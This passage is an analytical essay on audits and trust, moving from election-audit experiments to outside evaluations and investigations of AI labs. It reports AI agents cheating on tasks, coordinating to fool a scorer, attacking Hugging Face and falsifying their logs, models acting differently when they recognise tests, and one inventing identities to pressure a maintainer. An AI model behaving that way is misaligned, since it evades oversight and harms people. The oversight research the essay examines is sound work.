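| Publication of the audit's results | Posted publicly, given to the media, not shared | Largest effect: public posting raised confidence, secrecy lowered it |
| Share of votes audited | 1%, 5%, 10% | Larger shares raised confidence |
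| Who ran the audit | Local officials, state officials, outside contractor | Contractor raised confidence |
| Difference found | 0, 10 or 100 ballots | No consistent effect |
| Winner's party | Democrat, Republican | None overall, because partisans cancelled out |
| Office | President, school board | None overall |

Jaffe and colleagues conclude that how officials conduct an audit matters much more to voters than what it finds, unless it uncovers exceptionally large errors. *Trust in the Count* (Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues), a later version accepted by a journal, reaches the same conclusion.

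Voters in the first experiment were reasonable to ignore the exact number of errors, since they had all read that the outcome had stood. An audit that finds ten errors in a large count may even be more believable than one that finds none. The features people preferred often improve an audit, since outsiders can check published results and a larger sample catches more mistakes.

However, an organisation can give an audit these features without making it better at catching misconduct. It can hire an outside contractor, show the contractor only records it has chosen, and publish the findings in full. The experiment's respondents would have considered this audit independent and transparent, although it might have almost no chance of detecting misconduct. They would have given a thorough but confidential audit a lower rating, even if it had forced officials to correct serious faults.

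The preference for outsiders also depends on party. Republicans and independents favoured outside contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this split to reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican legislators hired outsiders whom Democrats attacked as partisan. Respondents could not tell from the label "outside contractor" who had chosen the contractor or whether it was competent.

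### When a better audit looks worse

People prefer audits that check a large share of the ballots, which can lead them to favor the weaker audit. Suppose two counties each report a 2-point margin, and both compare randomly drawn ballots with the machine's record of each one. The first county checks 10,000 of its million ballots, or 1%. The second checks 200 of its 2,000, or 10%. The second audit is weaker despite the larger share because it checks far fewer ballots.

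To turn a tie into a 40-vote lead in the small county, the machine would have to misread at least 20 ballots. A random sample of 200 of the 2,000 ballots would have about a 12% chance of missing all 20. In the large county, the machine would have to misread at least 10,000 ballots, and the chance of missing all of them is practically zero. Respondents in the experiment would still have tended to prefer the small county's audit, because they saw only the percentage. Without knowing the size of either county or the margin, they couldn't have worked out which check was stronger.

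Risk-limiting audits can confirm a statewide election result from a few hundred ballots. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) asked 105 Americans about such audits and found that they felt less confident when told how many ballots the auditors would check. The study was small, but the reaction is understandable, since most people have never seen the calculation showing that so few ballots are enough.

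Strong evidence can also fail to persuade people who have heard about it for years. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiled audit results from across the country. In a 2023 survey that Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cite, only 36% of Republicans accepted Biden as the rightful winner.

### Losing, and what leaders say

Supporters of a losing party trust elections less than supporters of the winner almost everywhere. People tend to expect their own side to win, and may take a surprising defeat as a sign of cheating. In 2020 nearly 37% of Republicans expected Donald Trump to win by "quite a bit", although he was well behind in the polls. The effects of observers, videos and tours look modest beside these loyalties:

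| Comparison, on four-point scales | Difference |
|---|---|
| Praise instead of criticism from observers, Tunisia | 0.10 |
| Official video instead of a commercial, four US states | 0.12 |
| After a Maricopa tour instead of before, no comparison group | 0.23 |
| Voters for the winning party instead of everyone else, Tunisia | about 0.5 |
| Democrats instead of Republicans, before the US videos | about 0.6 |

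The questions differed between studies, so only the rough sizes of the effects are comparable. A 30-second video that closes a fifth of the gap between the parties is still impressive for its cost.

Leaders can widen or narrow the gap. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues report that Trump's claims of a rigged election reduced trust among his supporters, and they judge that confidence is easier to damage than to build. Public confidence rose after Trump won the 2024 election. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters’ Confidence in Elections* attributes changes in opinion partly to prominent officials who stopped denying election results, but the effect of Republican leaders' words is hard to separate from the effect of their party's win. Either could raise confidence without any improvement in how officials count or audit votes.

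Voters can trust an election too much when their side wins, because they have little reason to ask whether anyone checked the result properly. After Trump's victory in 2016, Republicans were 30 points less likely than Democrats to say that foreign countries had tried to influence the election, although US intelligence agencies had concluded that this had happened.

Nobody knows how long most of the experimental effects last, because Bush and Prather, Jaffe and colleagues, and Gaudette and colleagues all measured trust in the same interview or survey in which people received the information. Partisan distrust can last for years. The gap that opened in 2020 was still there after the 2022 midterms, even though Republicans had won back the House of Representatives.

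Repeated exposure to good evidence may slowly weaken distrust without ending it. Among Republicans who thought Biden's victory illegitimate, the share who said they had "solid evidence" fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who reported "suspicion only" doubled to 30%. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues link this to the accumulating evidence against the fraud claims, but nobody randomly assigned people to hear it.

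### From elections to AI companies

These experiments were about elections, so applying them to AI companies takes some guesswork. No political party wins or loses when a lab passes an audit, and people with weak opinions about a company may be easier to sway than committed partisans. But most people know even less about testing AI models than about counting votes. About half of Jaffe and colleagues' respondents didn't know how many states audit their elections, and someone that unfamiliar with AI evaluations would have to judge an audit by things like the auditor's name and whether the report is public.

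An experiment could test whether trust in AI companies depends on the quality of the audit. Researchers would show people summaries of an audit of one company, attributing half the summaries to a well-known auditor and half to an obscure one. Within each half, they would tell some people that the auditor had chosen which test records to read, and others that the company had chosen them. If the auditor's fame raised trust but who chose the records made no difference, a company could gain public confidence by hiring a famous auditor and showing it very little.

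## What can testing a finished model reveal about how a lab behaves?

In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers check a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its public release. Outside testers can sometimes show that a company has overstated a model's safety. But they usually get access to the model when its training is nearly complete, and they can learn little from it about how the company behaved before then.

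### How an outside evaluation runs

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, after eighteen days with the model. OpenAI then had four days to act on the report before the public release on 17 November.

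SecureBio tested several versions because the model has two layers of protection against biological misuse. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers add a second barrier. One version had both layers, another had only the trained refusals, and a "railfree" version had neither. The railfree version shows what the model can do without either protection.

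The most important finding came from testing with only the classifiers turned off. An early version rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's biology tests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. A tester with access only to the fully protected model would have missed the problem, because that model refused throughout.

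In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final version, a railfree version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). It still couldn't get a firm measurement of the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the software tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and its score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

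Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. This testing carries its own risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was ready to resume most evaluations by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies set their own launch dates, so models can launch during such a pause with less outside testing.

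Testers usually can't publish freely. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they sign confidentiality agreements and may accept payment that doesn't depend on the results. They need OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the company says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts treat the output of any unreleased version as confidential, including whatever testers discover with it. OpenAI never releases the version without guardrails, so it keeps control of those results even after it launches the ordinary model.

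METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't show that OpenAI removed anything, but when companies have this power, readers see only the reports they approve and wouldn't know if a critical one had been blocked. Companies can agree to looser terms, as did those covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which had no right to approve it.

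### How far into the model testers can look

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish levels of access by what an auditor can do with the model:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Standard tests and attempts to get around safeguards |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better-targeted attacks |
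| De facto white-box | Can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it | Further training and study of the model's internal workings |
| White-box | Full access, including the weights | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Checks on how the company built and tested the model |

An auditor with white-box access can examine a model's weights and activations. Weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and activations are the values it computes from them while producing an answer.

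The paper's first argument against relying on black-box access is that nobody can try every possible input, so testers have to guess which might cause trouble and can easily miss a rare failure or a hidden trigger. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to bring out abilities it has but doesn't show. Researchers have almost entirely undone some models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model has lost the ability. The argument most relevant to misconduct is that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

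Google took a different view when lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021. It wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. That is fair, because source code reveals little about what a model has learned, but it isn't an argument against examining weights or fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues couldn't compare real audits done at different levels of access because, as far as the public knew in early 2024, companies had given outsiders only black-box access to their leading models and a few documents. One of their objections is that black-box testers can't study a model separately from its filters. The SecureBio test suggests that a company can easily address this, since OpenAI supplied versions with different layers of safeguards switched off, though the testers had to trust that each version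 was what OpenAI said it was.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which can change how it behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this makes black-box results unreliable, especially in tests for deception. If a model behaves well only when it notices it is being tested, it can pass the test and then act differently in public use.

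Apollo measured the effect in a joint project with OpenAI by editing the o3 model's chain of thought. When researchers removed passages about possibly being in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A test without this edit would have found only a little over half as many covert actions. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders can't run this experiment without permission to edit the model's reasoning.

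A model can also recognise a test without any mention of it in the chain of thought. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, but explicit mentions of being tested in only 0.8%, so someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed most of them.

Apollo therefore wants testers to have, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks for "access parity", meaning outside testers should get whatever the company's own testers used unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. For example, Anthropic has suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test and then checked whether the model behaved worse, and access parity would let outsiders do the same. Apollo tests models for the leading labs and would benefit from these changes, but much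 of its evidence comes from the companies' own publications.

Current access falls well short of this. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the raw chain of thought. Neither its description of external testing nor METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol mentions giving testers access to activations or letting them fine-tune the model. Testers still get more than customers, to whom OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

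Evaluation awareness is not misconduct by the company, which may know as little about it as its testers do. But if the company's internal measurements showed that a model had recognised most of the tests, and the company published the good scores without mentioning this, it would be misreporting them.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

A model's chain of thought has given outsiders their best view of why it acts as it does. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to show that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so the chain of thought may leave out more of what led to an answer. They have also become better at controlling what their chain of thought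 includes when told to.

凤凰网科技 points out that this last finding comes from tests with explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. Even so, the trend makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour with each new generation of models. In a hypothetical case, a tester's chance of spotting a hidden motive in the text could fall from 60% to 30%, even if the tester reads just as carefully and writes the same report.

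*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a way to track the decline. It divides monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, all of which must hold, and gives each an indicator. If several indicators show problems at once, the earliest affected condition in the sequence is where monitoring first failed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In early 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was little chance its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, for instance by quietly weakening safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checks the argument claim by claim. As in METR's pilot review (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted report and a draft critique by its own staff. METR also asked for more information on over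 two dozen points.

METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with some of the claims supporting it:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The argument considers mainly one stage of training |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Only minor issues |
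| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | The model may recognise artificial tests |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agreed | Few direct measurements of hidden reasoning |

The third claim matters most, because an assessment that finds no problems is worth little if the model could have hidden its goals. Anthropic had relied heavily on invented scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them as invented or how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

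METR's other major objection was to Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, which came mainly from a survey of 16 staff members. At first, three said the model would likely be able to do so within three months, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, leaving no participants who thought it would be possible within three months. They may have misread the question, but METR thought the follow-up could have put pressure on them. Instead of a survey, it recommended tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

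METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or dramatic new abilities. Public use covers far more situations than any test. If a model misbehaves in a fraction r of conversations, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without misbehaviour are good evidence against a rate of one in a thousand or more, but not against much lower rates. At ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in ten thousand would produce 1,000 cases, and somebody would probably notice. Real users also bring real tasks, which the model is less likely to treat as tests.

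But a few weeks without visible problems is weaker evidence about sabotage than about open misbehaviour, because successful sabotage would go unnoticed. Anthropic's assessment also focused on use inside the company, which the public doesn't see. And a reviewer who has to decide before release has no record of public use to consult.

Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR reports that it only had to reword one minor point, about how training had changed between models. Anthropic also revised its own report in response to a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) produced two versions in the same way when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated AI research in May. METR withdrew several other objections because of private answers from Anthropic, which readers cannot check.

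### Which misconduct leaves a trace in the model

Model tests are best at exposing overstated claims of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as the company's most aligned. In a new OpenAI test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. But Constantin (2026) reported that in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks on the software supply chain, including pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests were different, so OpenAI's figure may be accurate, and the model may still behave better than its predecessors. However, a reader who saw only the 0% figure would have had far too much confidence in the model.

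Outsiders generally have to rerun a company's test to catch a false number. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that replication can uncover mistakes in the original testing, while a review of the method on paper can't catch errors that arise only when someone runs the test. Outsiders can replicate a test only if the company supplies the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model.

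Outsiders can also expose weaknesses in a company's own evaluation. If they give the model better tools or more attempts and it scores much higher, the company underestimated what the model can do. Fresh questions can reveal that a model was trained on test material. A model that gets 90% on published questions and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty has probably seen the published ones. Neither result shows whether anyone at the company meant to mislead.

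Testing a finished model has almost no chance of revealing that a company broke an internal rule or hid a theft, because neither usually changes the model. Suppose a company's safety framework requires a test before staff start using a model, and the company runs it a month late. The model is the same as if the company had run the test on time. It is also the same after somebody steals a copy, so outsiders could test it for a year without learning of a theft the company had hidden.

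Testing a finished model gives only partial evidence about the choices made in training. Those choices shape the model's behaviour, but different choices can produce the same behaviour, and testers who find a fault can rarely tell whether it came from carelessness, bad luck or a decision to ignore a warning. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need documents and data from the development process to trace a problem to its cause, which would mean verifying the company's training records.

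### Should checks depend on the release date?

One objection to pre-deployment evaluation is that it comes at the worst time. Companies are in a hurry to launch, and if a safety check could delay them, staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly rather than well. The check may also come too late for a model that staff already use, and it may never happen for one the company doesn't release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) supports part of this objection, noting that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

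Companies could instead report every three months on all their most capable models, including those only staff can use. This would ease the rush, but a new model could do harm before the next report. Until then, outsiders would have to assume that findings about the previous model still applied, which is less safe to assume the faster models improve.

Defenders of release-based checks can reply that outsiders have leverage at launch, because the company then has a reason to cooperate. SecureBio reported the weak safeguard in GPT-6.2 Astra in time for OpenAI to fix it before the model's public release. METR's review of Opus 4.6 led Anthropic to revise its report, but the model had already been public for weeks.

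In the SecureBio case, OpenAI could fix the safeguard with little or no delay to its launch, so we don't know whether the testers' leverage would have been enough if the fix had required a six-month delay. Testers working under a voluntary agreement couldn't have forced the company to wait. But they could use the weeks before a launch, when the company most wants their report, to negotiate regular access to the models its staff are already using.

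## What have outside investigators been able to see inside AI companies?

Testers who have only the finished model can't tell whether a company ran a required test late or hid a theft. Investigators who work with the company's records and staff have a better chance of finding out. METR did this three times in 2026, on different terms each time. It assessed four companies together in February and March, investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI in July and August, and studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August to October.

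| | Four-company pilot | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR's question, on a process worked out with the companies | Seven agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI | Pace of AI research; Anthropic dropped one planned check |
| Time | One-month assessment window | Six days on site, in three visits | Eleven weeks |
| Material | Each company's best internal models, private information | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews |
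| Company's power over the report | Redaction and silent exit, no veto | Redaction | Redaction |
| Payment | No fee | No fee, about $400,000 of free model use | No fee, free model use |
| Main finding | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| Main limit | Not designed for robust accountability | Too much data to analyse without unreliable AI help | Readers can't see most of the key evidence |

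### A report that companies could leave

In the pilot, METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied private information about how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use and how quickly its models were improving.

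METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to create one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

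Because the pilot examined companies at a fixed time, it avoided the rush before a launch and could cover models that only staff were using. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft as a courtesy and made small edits in response, but it didn't need their approval.

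Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. This "silent exit" weakens the evidence about the companies that stayed less than one might expect. Suppose METR had a 30% chance of discovering serious misconduct at a dishonest company, every company it caught left, and honest companies always stayed. A dishonest company would then have a 70% chance of appearing in the report. A reader who began 80% confident that a company was honest would be 85% confident after seeing it there without criticism. The reader would also be 85% confident if METR had instead named every company it caught and this one was not among them.

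If a company can silently leave an investigation, the public can't distinguish a company that METR caught misbehaving from one it never approached. This also weakens deterrence, since a company that expects to be able to leave has less reason to behave well before the investigators arrive.

The calculation also assumes that METR would have published any misconduct it found at a company that stayed in the pilot, but the pilot's other terms make that uncertain. Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any notice. If a company had broken one of its own safety rules in a way that didn't change METR's view of the risk from rogue agents, the company could have removed that information without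 METR noting the redaction.

METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it admits that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies influenced such decisions. Readers can't tell which of these claims a more detached investigator would also have left out.

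Anonymity also misdirects blame. Suppose a report revealed that one of four participating companies had poor monitoring but didn't name it. Readers with no other information would assign each company a 25% chance of being the one. The three careful companies would share the blame for the fourth's failure, and the fourth would escape most of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second engagement began with an incident rather than a planned assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that it called its "highly persistent internal model". The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

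Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited, which the test's creators hadn't realised. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found that they could leave messages for other agents, and on 8 July began using a shared message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work of fooling the automatic scorer.

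On 11 July the agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. About 700 of them took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

The agents believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would read the records of their work, and some falsified parts of those records. The falsification METR found was small in scale, but it matters to anyone investigating an AI company because logs of what agents did are often the main evidence.

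### Three visits to OpenAI

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The next evening, METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra arrived at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The seven questions, as METR describes them, concern what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with records. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI was also writing its own report on the incident, which METR's team didn't see before publication and had no mandate to check.

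Within those limits, the access was unusually good. OpenAI supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and its staff answered questions while still trying to understand the incident themselves. But the investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't run it again under slightly different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

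The original plan was for a single two-day visit. In their first private report, the investigators asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and OpenAI invited them back for a second visit on 5 and 6 August to clear this up and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for a third visit on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

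On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", which messages on the board often mentioned, was the name of an agent. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. The name usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. According to the published account, this agent directed hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. If the team had published after its first visit, it would have misidentified the main organiser and worked from fewer transcripts.

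OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, which METR says greatly strengthened the report. But OpenAI had planned for only two days, and the investigators came back because it invited them. A company with something to hide could have declined to answer more questions and still advertised that independent experts had investigated.

Even with the fuller data, the three investigators couldn't have read everything closely. To get through 1,300 transcripts in six days on site, each would have had to read about 72 a day, and METR describes every transcript as extremely long. The investigators therefore relied heavily on an OpenAI model for the analysis. METR warns that the AI agents it used were often unreliable, and it combined kinds of message that its automatic classifier couldn't distinguish.

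A model might also overlook the same things as the related models it is analysing, so an independent check is useful. For one estimate, METR drew 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the main organiser. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Random selection prevents cherry-picking, but it can't reveal runs that are missing from the collection. In a risk-limiting audit, officials should account for all the ballots before anyone draws a sample. METR had no complete list to check against, and knew that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing.

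Readers of the public report see less than the investigators did. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, which led to some edits. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If they had failed to agree on the wording for an important redaction, METR could have said so at the top of the report.

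### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as its staff did. By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards.

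According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Although this access was described as "employee-like", METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

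METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

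Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

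The most revealing result came from comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

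METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If that threshold depends on a numerical estimate, whether the estimate is "below two" or "roughly two" could affect what the company has to do next.

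This does not prove misconduct, since 1.97 is less than two and a company trying to deceive METR would have been foolish to hand over the private version. But the public wording hid a doubt that the company had recorded internally, and nobody could have discovered this by testing its models.

Anthropic also narrowed the study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, since computing budgets are commercially sensitive. Still, the check was one of the few parts of the study that could have shown whether the company's spending matched its stated priorities. METR did disclose that the check had been dropped, whereas the pilot's terms would have allowed a whole company to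 be left out of the record.

### Redactions with and without a veto

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to keep out confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

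METR added a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and research bottlenecks. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions matter more. If the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, a competent summary might have been nearly as useful as the data, but where experts could reasonably disagree, readers lose the chance to reach a different conclusion.

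Another METR team reviewed a different section of the same risk report at about the same time, under stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's internal version. They began before Anthropic announced its new access policy. The company could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

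The October review was published without redactions, partly because the reviewers had seen little that Anthropic needed to protect. The November team had seen far more, so more of its report was sensitive. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor guide to the quality of an investigation, and in this case it would lead readers to prefer the weaker one. Readers learn more from knowing what the investigators saw and whether they were free to state their conclusions.

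METR has published a detailed investigation of OpenAI's agents, but the public so far appears to have no equivalent outside account of incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test by Britain's AISI, according to Anthropic's account as reported by Bot Mutiny. METR's research page listed nothing between the OpenAI investigation of 26 August and a study dated 20 November. This is not conclusive, since METR publishes some work elsewhere on its site.

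### Can an invited investigator be independent?

The main objection, raised by a reader commenting on METR's summary of the pilot, is that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR partly agrees. During the OpenAI investigation, its team worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident. METR says this worry affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that, in Anthropic's case, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

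Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It does accept free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. The free use in the OpenAI investigation was worth roughly $400,000, less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026. Donors could fairly easily pay for that use instead, but they can't provide access to a company's private records.

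Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions. It is harder to say whether an organisation is operationally independent of a company when its most important work needs that company's permission. Job offers can also create ties. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team examining Anthropic had discussed a role there and received an offer during or before the project, that the person turned it down, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

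METR can criticise the companies that host it. In May 2026 it publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of automated research. METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. The November finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold was also unwelcome, at least on safety grounds.

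The headline result is harder to interpret. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A report that the company was improving its models twice as fast was awkward for Amodei's argument but may have appealed to some investors. Its publication therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic tolerates bad news.

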